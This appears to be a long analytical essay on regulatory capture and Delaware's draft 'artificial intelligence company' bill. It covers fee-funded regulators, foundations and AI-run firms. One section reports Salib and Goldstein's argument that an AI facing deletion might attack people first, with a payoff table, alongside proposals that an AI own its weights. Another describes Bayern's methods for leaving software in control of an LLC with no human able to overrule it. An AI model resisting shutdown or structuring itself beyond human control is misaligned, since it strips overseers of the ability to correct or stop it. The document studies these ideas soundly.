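In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The Washington Post later reported that OTS officials had presented their agency to Countrywide's executives as the less antagonistic regulator. Sixteen months after the move, Bank of America completed its purchase of the failing company. Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before the switch, so the switch can't explain them, but it shows that a large lender could leave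 a regulator it disliked.

Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, was worth far more to the agency. By the Senate investigators' figures, it supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008. Goff (2010) reported in *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* that the Senate panel thought regulators had been too close to the bank's executives to stop its shoddy lending. Agency examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems at the bank in five years, but their superiors accepted its managers' promises to improve and kept rating it as fundamentally sound until 2008. John Reich, the agency's director by then, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email.

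The best evidence that fees mattered is the contrast between the OTS and the FDIC, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits and would have to pay if the bank failed. The FDIC looked at the bank in 2008 and pressed for a lower rating. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes how the OTS resisted the FDIC's involvement. The OTS stood to lose a large part of its budget if Washington Mutual closed, whereas the FDIC's potential losses grew the longer a failing bank stayed open.

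The OTS eventually closed Washington Mutual on September 25, 2008, after depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in about ten days. The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Dependence on fees therefore seems to have delayed the closure but not prevented it, since by then a collapse would have ended the fees anyway.

The evidence only partly shows that the OTS met Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The public plainly had an interest in Washington Mutual lending soundly, and the agency repeatedly failed to make it do so. There is less evidence that the bank caused this leniency. Many OTS officials believed in light regulation, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General told the Senate in 2010 that the bank had failed because of its managers' high-risk strategy. In *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Senate investigators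 also blamed weak rules and infighting between agencies. Countrywide acted more openly, by moving to the regulator it preferred. Together, the two cases make a good argument for capture, though neither would be enough alone.

The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS and transferred most of its responsibilities for supervising thrifts to the OCC in July 2011. This ended the competition between the two agencies, but the OCC is also funded by fees from banks.

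An agency funded by fees from the firms it regulates has a reason not to close them, and that reason is stronger for firms that provide a larger share of the agency's income. Closing a bank that pays 15% of the budget means dismissing staff, while closing one of ten thousand firms that pay equal amounts has no noticeable effect.

### Delaware's income from companies

Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from the companies registered there, about a third of all state revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. But no single company provides much of that money. In 2025 the largest corporations paid at most $250,000 each in annual franchise tax, or about 0.01% of $2 billion. Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's income was more than a thousand times larger.

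Delaware could therefore revoke one large company's charter at almost no direct cost, but other companies might see this and leave. In 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, Elon Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware too. The following March, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals that benefit a controlling owner. Legislators said they were restoring balance to the law, but the timing suggests they were also worried about losing companies.

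Defenders of Delaware reply that lax rules would hurt the state. Investors value its expert judges and predictable law, and they would pay less for shares in Delaware companies if the state let managers cheat them. Congress can also overrule Delaware. The law professor Mark Roe argued in 2003 that Delaware's main competitor in making corporate law is the federal government rather than another state, because the federal government can take over any subject that Delaware handles badly.

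The reputation argument is persuasive for investors, who can choose which shares to buy. It is less reassuring for someone whose computer an AI-run firm has hacked, because that person had no say in where the firm was incorporated. The threat of federal law better protects people outside the company, but only if Congress pays attention.

Delaware's Secretary of State's office registers companies and collects their fees, while a separate official, the elected attorney general, decides whether to seek revocation. When the state approved OpenAI's restructuring, Governor Matt Meyer noted with pride in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) that the company had always called Delaware its corporate home. The subpoena that Baker reported a year later is evidence against simple capture, although it cost the state no fees.

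AI-run firms could make states more dependent on the fees companies pay, because software could form companies far faster than people do. If Delaware eventually had a million AI-run firms, each paying the $300 a year that an ordinary LLC paid in 2025, it would collect $300 million a year from them, roughly 5% of its revenue. Officials could still close any one of these firms with little loss of revenue, but whoever writes the state budget would seriously resist a proposal to abolish the whole category.

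### AI companies' lobbying and election money

Kevin Wei and colleagues published an early study of capture in AI policy in 2024, based on interviews with 17 policy experts. The experts worried most about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews help identify channels of influence, but 17 people's impressions can't establish how often companies got the policies they wanted.

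Spending has grown quickly since then. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $720,000 in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues other than AI, spent about $26 million that year.

Election money now far exceeds either developer's lobbying budget. Leading the Future, a political group that prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic reported giving $40 million to Public First Action since February 2026, according to News From The States. That group opposes a White House proposal to stop states from passing AI laws and supports restrictions on selling chips to China.

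In September 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for attorney general, paid for by a new political group linked to the AI industry. Delaware's attorney general can seek to dissolve companies chartered in the state, which include Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no public evidence that any candidate promised leniency, but future attorneys general will know that AI companies can pay for advertising in their elections.

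By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this spending is evidence that companies acted, but it is less clear that policy moved in their favor. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the ban. New York is a better example of industry success. Its legislature passed a safety law for advanced AI in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After heavy lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only once legislators had agreed to cut the maximum to $1 million. The cut doesn't prove capture, because she also had a legitimate reason to seek changes: she wanted the law to resemble California's.

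The industry is also divided, which Stigler's simple version does not allow for. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" based on scaring people, meaning that it wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals. Critics of Leading the Future accuse its donors of wanting to escape regulation. Each side can now pay to expose the other, which should make it harder for either to capture a regulator quietly. But their interests could coincide on dissolution, since no AI company wants it to be easy for officials to dissolve one.

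### Who wrote Delaware's AI company bill

Delaware's draft bill would let AI agents manage a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), during a supervised trial. At a meeting of the state's AI Commission, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said that AI agents could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC under existing law, Government Technology reported. In July 2025, Delaware News, the state's press service, announced that a legislative resolution had given the commission until January 2026 to draft a bill.

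The draft is dated June 2, 2026. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for it.

Six weeks later, Patibanda-Sanchez presented the plan in Fortune with John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI agents for legal and compliance work. They wrote in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) that a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" was developing the framework for industry engagement, and they invited other companies that build AI agents to help. Norm Ai's website introduces its copy of the article as an announcement of the company's partnership with the state.

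Stan (2026) objected in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the program had written the plan with the founder of the firm building it. This is slightly overstated, because the two are known to have written only the article together, and the draft bill already existed. There is still a conflict of interest, because Norm Ai could sell its products to the new companies, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told the AI Commission that a successful new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

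The draft would also weaken the division between collecting fees and enforcing the law. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would have the Secretary of State chair the committee that admits companies and can expel them, while application fees would go into an account belonging to her office. She would appoint two of the committee's ten voting members, and the governor, who also appoints her, would choose four more. Together, she and those six appointees could outvote the other three members, who are the attorney general, the chief justice and the head of the AI Commission. Committee members would have to keep the program's records confidential, and nobody could challenge their decisions under the state's usual law for reviewing agencies. Quinn adds that the bill would exempt many records from public disclosure.

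Dependence on industry information is also a risk. Applicants would describe the dangers of their own products, and the Secretary of State's office would have ten business days to review each application before making a recommendation. Capture is harder, though, because fees may do no more than roughly cover the program's costs and the committee could not waive another agency's rules without that agency's consent.

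On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that he wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer also complained of a lack of transparency. Roe described this kind of federal pressure. Comer and Meyer belong to opposing parties, but a partisan motive wouldn't make Comer's questions invalid.

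Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez answer that software will do business whether or not Delaware acts. If no American state offers such firms a legal home, they argue, the firms will operate offshore or anonymously, where no court can reach them. A registered company gives an injured person someone to sue. The trial program would also end after 30 months. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, says that no clear party is currently accountable when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong. Supporters can also point out that a state would struggle to write workable rules for AI agents without consulting people who build them.

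The last point is sound, and Carpenter and Moss would not count advice from industry as capture. The argument about offshore firms is weaker, because a firm that sells to Americans usually depends on customers, banks or suppliers within the jurisdiction of American courts.

By their standard, the case for capture in Delaware is incomplete. The public interest is fairly easy to state. People harmed by an AI-run firm should be able to recover their losses, and officials should be able to close it. It is hard to say how far the bill moves the law in the industry's favor. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that its protection for owners seemed too generous, but owners of ordinary LLCs already have limited liability. Norm Ai has clearly helped promote the plan, but nobody has shown that it changed the draft. Legislators have not yet introduced the bill, let alone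 shown a pattern of favoring the industry.

Earlier drafts and the emails between officials, lawyers and companies could fill most of these gaps, especially if they show who proposed the protection for owners and the confidentiality rules. Comer has asked about industry involvement in a letter that Meyer's office was still reviewing in late October. But Comer will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

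## Foundations, trusts and the case for protection from dissolution

A company that relies on friendly officials can lose them at the next election. A founder who wants an organization to last can instead choose a legal form that leaves nobody with the right to sell it or close it for profit. There are some good reasons to do this.

### Organizations without owners

Suppose the two sisters give their bakery to a charitable foundation that trains unemployed people as bakers. A foundation has a purpose, some property and a board, but no shareholders. Neither the sisters nor their heirs can take the oven back. The board can usually vote to close the foundation, but it must give whatever remains after paying its debts to another charity, so no board member gets richer by closing it.

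A charity has no owners to complain about bad management, so the attorney general supervises it on the public's behalf. The attorney general can use this power to keep a business going as well as to end one. In 2002 the trust that funds a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company, which it controlled. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because it could hurt the town. The judge agreed, and the trust abandoned the sale.

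In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries. Under English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all of the property can end the trust and divide the property among themselves. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so nobody can end it this way. English courts rarely enforce a purpose trust unless its purpose is charitable, but Delaware also allows them for business. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all of the company's voting shares into a purpose trust.

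The Dutch stichting is a foundation without members, and its purpose need not be charitable. *European M&A* (2016), a guide by the law firm Skadden, explains that because a stichting has no owners or beneficiaries, a court can't end its management of assets for their sake.

| Form | Who has no power to end it | Who still has some power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable foundation | The founder and the founder's heirs | Its board, which must leave the property to charity; the attorney general, through a court |
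| Purpose trust | Beneficiaries, because there are none | A court, usually at the request of someone the founder named to enforce the purpose |
| Dutch stichting | Members and shareholders, because there are none | Its board, unless the founding documents forbid it; a court, at the public prosecutor's request |
| Foundation-owned company | Outside investors, who can't buy control | The foundation, within the limits of its charter; creditors and the state, through a court |

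A legislature can change the law behind all of these forms, although the *Dartmouth* decision, which concerned Dartmouth College, a charity without owners, limits what American states can do to existing charters.

### The stichting as a takeover defence

Dutch companies often use a stichting to block a hostile takeover. The company gives the stichting a call option, the right to buy new preference shares when it chooses. For example, a company might have 500 million ordinary shares worth €40 each and let the stichting buy 500 million preference shares at their face value of one cent each. The stichting would then pay €5 million for half the votes in a €20 billion company. A bank loan can cover the whole price, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Dutch Poison Pill*. A bidder who bought most of the ordinary shares would still not control the company.

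Mylan, a generic drug maker that had recently moved its legal home to the Netherlands, used this defence against its Israeli rival Teva in 2015. Fierce Pharma's *The stichting strikes back* reported that Mylan's stichting bought enough shares in July to control 50% of the company. Teva dropped its bid within a week. Zee News noted that another foundation had protected the Dutch telecoms company KPN from a Mexican bidder in 2013.

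The defence is supposed to be temporary. Jones Day's *Shedding Light on the Dutch "Stichting"* explains that the foundation's board must be independent and must not act merely to entrench the company's managers. Once the threat has passed, the company should arrange to buy back the shares. A stichting protects a company only from buyers and rebellious shareholders, so Mylan's could outvote Teva but could not have stopped a prosecutor or a bankruptcy court.

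### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Danish foundations permanently own large companies, including the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts about 400 foundations that matter to the economy because they own companies. Their charters usually make keeping the company the foundation's main aim. Nobody can dissolve such a foundation while its purpose remains valid, except in bankruptcy.

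*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others.

Part of this gap comes from how foundations acquire companies. A typical founder might hand over the business about 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail young never join the foundation-owned group. But the gap persists among firms that reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

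The foundation-owned firms were also much bigger, averaging 817 employees against 38, and the survival estimates do not adjust for size. Thomsen and colleagues ran a separate analysis that adjusted for size, profits and industry. In a given year, a foundation-owned firm's odds of disappearing through closure or merger were about 36% lower than those of other firms. Against family-owned firms alone, the odds were about 29% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having one committed owner, whether a family or a foundation.

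Founders may also choose foundations for companies that are already cautious. The foundation-owned firms relied less on debt, which helps a company survive a bad year whoever owns it. The study is reasonable evidence that these firms cope well with markets, but it did not examine whether they can resist a government.

A legislature can discourage foundation ownership of companies without abolishing it. American tax law heavily penalizes most private foundations that control a business, and foundation-owned companies are rare in the United States.

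### The dead hand and the monasteries

Medieval kings worried about organizations that could hold land forever. When an ordinary landholder died, his lord collected a payment from the heir, managed the land if the heir was a child, and took it back if there was no heir. An abbey never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". Edward I banned new gifts of land to religious houses in 1279, but the Crown soon sold exemptions.

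No monk could demand a share of an abbey's land, and no donor's heir could dissolve the abbey to get a gift back, but Parliament could dissolve it. In 1536 Parliament closed religious houses with incomes below £200 a year and gave their property to Henry VIII. Royal officials then pressed the larger houses to surrender one at a time. An act of 1539 confirmed the surrenders, settling any doubt about whether an abbot could give away his abbey. By 1541 more than 800 houses had closed.

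Dissolving the monasteries did serious harm. Tens of thousands of people in northern England rebelled in late 1536, partly to save the monasteries, and the king executed about 200 of the rebels. He later executed three abbots. Many former monks received pensions, but the sick and poor lost hospitals, and London's leaders had to petition the king to get some of them back.

The Crown sold much of the monasteries' land to pay for wars, which gave the buyers a strong interest in keeping it. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament let them keep it. Parliament had shown that it could end organizations that had lasted for centuries, but it ended them largely because Henry VIII wanted their money. Anyone designing a power of dissolution has to consider that motive too.

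### OpenAI's charity

Attorneys general have a milder power over charitable property, and two of them used it during OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business. Its first restructuring plan would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in October 2025 they accepted a new version with conditions.

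The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main terms of the deal. Only the nonprofit may appoint the business's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.

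OpenAI also signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). OpenAI's business needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell its material assets, so investors can't break it up on their own. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

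Bonta's position here is stronger than in his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because California's charity law covers nonprofits from other states that hold assets in California. But notice doesn't let him veto a change, so if he opposed one, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Only two of its directors have to stay off the business's board, so the two boards can have mostly the same members. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but the staff forced it to reinstate him.

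The two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. A charity that keeps its existing structure gives officials no such opportunity.

### Why people lock assets in

The economic case for making organizations hard to dissolve begins with the partnership. Traditionally, any partner could leave at will and demand a share of the business, even if the others had to sell the machinery to pay. This worked poorly for a railroad, which may take years to build and is worth little in pieces. The legal scholar Margaret Blair argued in *Locking In Capital* (2003) that this problem is a large part of why nineteenth-century American businesses chose to incorporate. Shareholders in a corporation could sell their shares but could not withdraw the money they had put in.

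Owners' personal debts can threaten a business too. In *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006), Henry Hansmann, Reinier Kraakman and Richard Squire call the rules that protect a firm's assets from its owners' creditors entity shielding. With weak shielding, the firm's own creditors get paid first. With strong shielding, owners and their personal creditors also can't force the firm to liquidate. With complete shielding, the personal creditors have no claim on the firm, as with a charity.

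The bakery company has strong shielding, so if one sister fails to repay a personal loan, the lender may be able to take her shares but can't seize the oven. A bank can therefore lend to the bakery without investigating both sisters' finances, and the bakery can sign a ten-year lease.

This is a persuasive argument for restraining owners and their creditors, although owners who can't withdraw their money may be stuck with managers who waste it. But the argument gives courts little reason to spare a firm that seriously harms outsiders. The threat of dissolution by the state would discourage long projects mainly if investors could not predict when officials would act.

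### Dissolution as a political weapon

Officials have sometimes used this power against people they disliked. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to expel the NAACP, a civil rights group chartered in New York, because it had not registered in Alabama as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge banned it from operating before hearing its side, and later fined it $100,000 for refusing to hand over its members' names. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the demand for names violated the members' freedom of association. The ban lasted until 1964, when the Court ruled against Alabama again.

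In December 2021, Russia's Supreme Court ordered the liquidation of Memorial, which had documented Soviet repression since the late 1980s. The formal reason was that Memorial had failed to label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent". In court, a prosecutor also accused it of creating a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state. Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022.

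In both cases officials relied on paperwork violations, as Florida did when it closed dishonest brokerages over missing filings. Almost every organization breaks some filing rule eventually, so a government that can permanently dissolve organizations for breaking one can choose its targets. Requiring proof of serious harm and asking judges to try narrower remedies first would have made Alabama's case much harder to bring.

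Such rules would have protected Memorial less, because Russian courts rarely defy the government. A legal form without owners would not have saved it either.

These cases strongly support independent courts and high standards of proof, but they offer weaker support for protecting AI-run firms in particular, because the Supreme Court was defending the rights of the NAACP's human members. An AI-run firm might have no human members, although dissolving one that published news would still affect its readers.

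### Would legal rights for AI make people safer?

A newer argument concerns AI systems themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their owners don't share. The law would let the owner delete such a system at any time. The system would therefore have a reason to attack first, and people who expected this would have a reason to act even sooner. The two scholars illustrate the problem with made-up payoffs:

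| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000.

A right not to be shut down would not reliably prevent conflict between people and AIs. It takes something from people and gives it to the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that people will honor it for long. Salib and Goldstein expect more from rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI with these rights could trade with people, for example by designing a vaccine in return for computer time. If each trade is worth 3 units to both sides, each side earns more than 5,000 units after 1,667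 trades, which is more than it would gain from a successful attack.

The calculation leaves out the chance that trading will stop. If that chance is p after each trade, the expected total is 3/p, which exceeds 5,000 only when p is below 0.06%. Peace therefore depends on both sides expecting to trade for a very long time. An AI that earned its living through a company would have less reason to cooperate if it expected officials to dissolve the company on a whim.

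That is a good reason to prevent arbitrary dissolution, but the same argument supports dissolution as a penalty. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have something to lose, so that fines and bans can deter them. If courts dissolve only firms that have done serious harm, an AI can keep trading by obeying the law. A firm that nobody could dissolve would escape the heaviest penalty and could keep accumulating wealth. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, because a system that became powerful enough would no longer need to cooperate.

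An AI's contracts and property can also be secure even if its firm can be dissolved. In a winding up, an AI with a valid contract could be paid in turn, like the flour supplier, and would keep anything it owned in its own name. Protection is harder for an AI that can own things only through a company, such as an LLC without members. Dissolving that company would take everything the AI had, so an AI that expected this would have little left to lose.

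None of this gives today's AI-run firms a claim to protection. Salib and Goldstein consider current systems weak enough for people to control, and they think giving such systems rights would make little difference to safety.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI own the computers it needs and its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. This ownership would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. A court winding up a firm could then be unable to sell the firm's most valuable equipment to pay people the firm had injured.

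In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that the law could require an off-switch even for AI systems that might one day qualify as natural persons, the legal category that includes humans. The switch would suspend a system and preserve its weights, and they compare this to quarantine, which the law already allows. They see no conflict of rights for AI-run corporations, because a state can already dissolve any corporation it creates. They are right about the law, but dissolving a corporation does not switch off its software. The agent could go on to work for another company unless a court could also stop it.

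## Legal forms for firms run by AI

Software can't own property or sign a lease under American law, but a company can. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2019) argues that a founder can already leave software in control of a company with no owner to overrule it.

### The LLC without members

Bayern starts from the LLC because its owners can write nearly any rules they like into the operating agreement, the contract that governs the company. Suppose a founder has software that buys computing power in bulk and resells it. The method then has four steps:

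1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the servers and the rights in the software to the company.
4. The founder resigns as a member, and nobody takes the founder's place.

The company still exists and the agreement still binds it, so the software can sign contracts and spend money in the company's name. The software need not be very clever. For example, a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. Bayern accepts that the state could still sue to dissolve the company. The fourth step removes the owner's vote, which is how nearly all companies end.

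That step can trigger a rule about companies with no members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Delaware's own version dissolves the company unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days of the last one's departure. If the rule applies, the software has about three months before someone must wind up its company.

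A founder can try to override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement. The uniform act lists which of its provisions an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Read literally, the act would allow an agreement that lets the company continue without members. But the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, which fits poorly with a company that has none.

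The lawyer Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, expects judges to reject the arrangement. Scherer argues that even if the literal reading of LLC statutes is acceptable, the result violates their intent and structure, and that courts would stop it as they stop other technical abuses. Bayern replies that courts have accepted odd companies before. Lawyers once considered single-owner companies a loophole, and such companies are now common.

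The comparison supports Bayern's argument less than it seems to, because a company with one owner still has someone who can vote to close it. The 90-day rule also suggests that the statutes' drafters considered LLCs without members and wanted them to dissolve.

### Two companies that own each other

Cross-ownership avoids the problem. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and binds both to the software. The founder then makes each company a member of the other and resigns from both. Each company now has a member, so the 90 days never start. A could in theory vote to dissolve B, but only if the software decided it should.

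Corporate law limits this trick. A Delaware corporation can't vote shares in itself, even if it holds them through another corporation that it controls. Bayern points out that LLC statutes usually contain no such rule.

A founder could also keep human members but leave them powerless. The agreement might put the software in charge by default and let the members change that only by a unanimous vote of 500 people who have never met. Bayern calls such hurdles vetogates, a term from political science, and notes that small companies often require large majorities and end up deadlocked. One company he cites needed a supermajority of its board for every essential decision. Delaware's Court of Chancery dissolved it in 2009, at an investor's request, because the board was deadlocked. But a company run by software would keep operating even if its members could not agree, and members who were receiving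 profits would have little reason to sue.

No court is known to have ruled on an LLC that software controls without members, or on a pair of LLCs that own only each other. The first ruling would matter well beyond one state, because courts usually apply the law of the state that chartered a company to questions about who governs it. Bayern therefore thinks one friendly state would be enough. Stan mentions a 2023 paper in *Science*, co-written by John Nay of Norm Ai, which similarly argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company.

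Courts seem more likely to accept cross-ownership than a memberless LLC. A judge could reject the memberless LLC by applying the 90-day rule, but to reject two LLCs that own each other, the judge would have to create a rule that most LLC statutes lack.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. He defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity with no human controller. He expects such entities to do best at crime, because the police can't arrest software and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. The company would give the software an identity to trade under and, in effect, the rights that companies have. The software could own property, resist unreasonable searches, spend money on election campaigns and form more companies for other software to run.

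LoPucki's central claim is that a state would achieve very little by refusing to charter companies without human controllers, because states compete for companies and companies can move. Suppose Ohio required every LLC to prove that a human controlled it. An LLC run by software could file some papers, pay a fee and become a Wyoming LLC, much as the sugar trust moved to New Jersey. Other states would have little reason to copy Ohio. LoPucki predicts that this competition will end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

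States also often don't know who controls the companies they charter, and LoPucki observes that most states sell anonymous companies. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's complaint is about as true now as it was in 2018.

LoPucki argues more convincingly that the legal form would survive than that a particular firm would, since the firm's customers and bank accounts could still be in Ohio. He also assumed that software could soon run profitable businesses, which the trials of 2026 have only begun to support.

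Delaware is a good test of the claim about competition because it earns so much from charters. Its draft bill for AI-run firms is much stricter than its ordinary LLC law, which LoPucki would not have predicted. But the bill leaves the ordinary LLC available, so an AI-run firm that disliked the new rules could stay an LLC and pay $300 a year instead of $1,000.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

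The AIC does not exist yet. The measure on AI agents that legislative trackers show as passed is a resolution that only ordered officials to design a trial. PRIA's *Delaware HJR 7 w/ HA 1* lists it as signed by the governor, and LegiPlex's *Delaware 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* gives July 23, 2025 as the date it passed. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that the legislature would not consider the company bill until the following year, and Quinn reported in mid-November that it was still a draft that nobody had introduced. The bill would need three-fifths of each house to pass because it imposes a tax.

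An AIC would have exactly one owner. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, an AIC can't own another AIC, so two AICs can't own each other. An AIC that loses its owner dissolves at once, without the 90 days that an LLC gets, and its operating agreement can't change this.

However, the owner can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and during the trial it could not be a human, because only organizations may apply. The two sisters could take part through their bakery company but not in their own names. The LLC that owns an AIC might itself be owned by another LLC, or by a pair of the kind Bayern describes. The committee that admits firms could reject such an applicant. But Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that she hopes to make the AIC part of permanent law if the trial goes well, Spotlight Delaware reported. If legislators then dropped the committee's review,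 filing a certificate would be enough to form an AIC.

Tying the AIC's existence to its owner's can force a healthy AIC to close while customers still rely on it. If the bakery company went bankrupt, it would automatically cease to be a member, and its AIC would have to wind up.

An AI agent would manage the company. If the company had no agent, the owner would run it and would have to appoint a new agent within 30 days. The owner would also name an individual to act on its behalf. That person would be a useful contact for a court but not an accountable human, because the draft does not make them responsible for controlling the agent.

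The rules on who pays for harm are the most complicated part of the draft. The AIC pays first, from its own assets. If it was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred, its owner can't be held liable on the argument that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument or agent. To be adequately capitalized, the AIC must, among other things, have assets that exceed its debts plus a minimum sum set by the Secretary of State, and hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash.

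Suppose the minimum is $50,000. An AIC with $300,000 in assets and $240,000 in debts passes, because its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum by $10,000. Then it injures a customer, who has a claim worth $20,000. Possible debts count too, so the AIC is now $10,000 short. The injured customer can't rely on the shortfall, because the AIC had enough capital on the day of the injury, but the next person it harms can.

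The owner is liable in any case for using the AIC to commit fraud or knowingly break the law, or for letting it act outside its stated purpose. The draft also presumes that an agent knows whatever it can work out from its own data and intends the foreseeable results of what it does. An AIC accused of fraud therefore could not simply argue that software has no intentions.

Two sections of the bill seem to contradict each other. One requires the owner to put in more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce this. Read literally, it could require the owner of an AIC that lost a $5 million lawsuit and had nothing left to put in more than $5 million. The other section protects the owner from having to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being its owner. The bill's principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the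 liability shield is the incentive for firms to join the trial, so he presumably did not intend that literal reading. Legislators should resolve the conflict before anyone relies on either section.

The AIC differs most from an ordinary company in how it can be dissolved. Its owner can dissolve it at will. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it for cause. Causes include unlawful activity, acting outside the stated purpose, being short of capital, and going 30 days without an AI agent. The judge may choose a milder remedy. The grounds for revoking an ordinary Delaware charter are narrower, and a creditor usually can't start the case.

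The Delaware General Assembly's draft would also let the Secretary of State order an AIC's dissolution during the trial without going to court, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that its owner had broken the rules or was about to. Harm to "the interests of this State or its residents" would also be enough. The owner could appeal only to the committee that she chairs. A similar power would have let Alabama's officials expel the NAACP in 1956 without going to court. The power is more tolerable in the trial because firms would join voluntarily, but it would be a poor model for permanent law.

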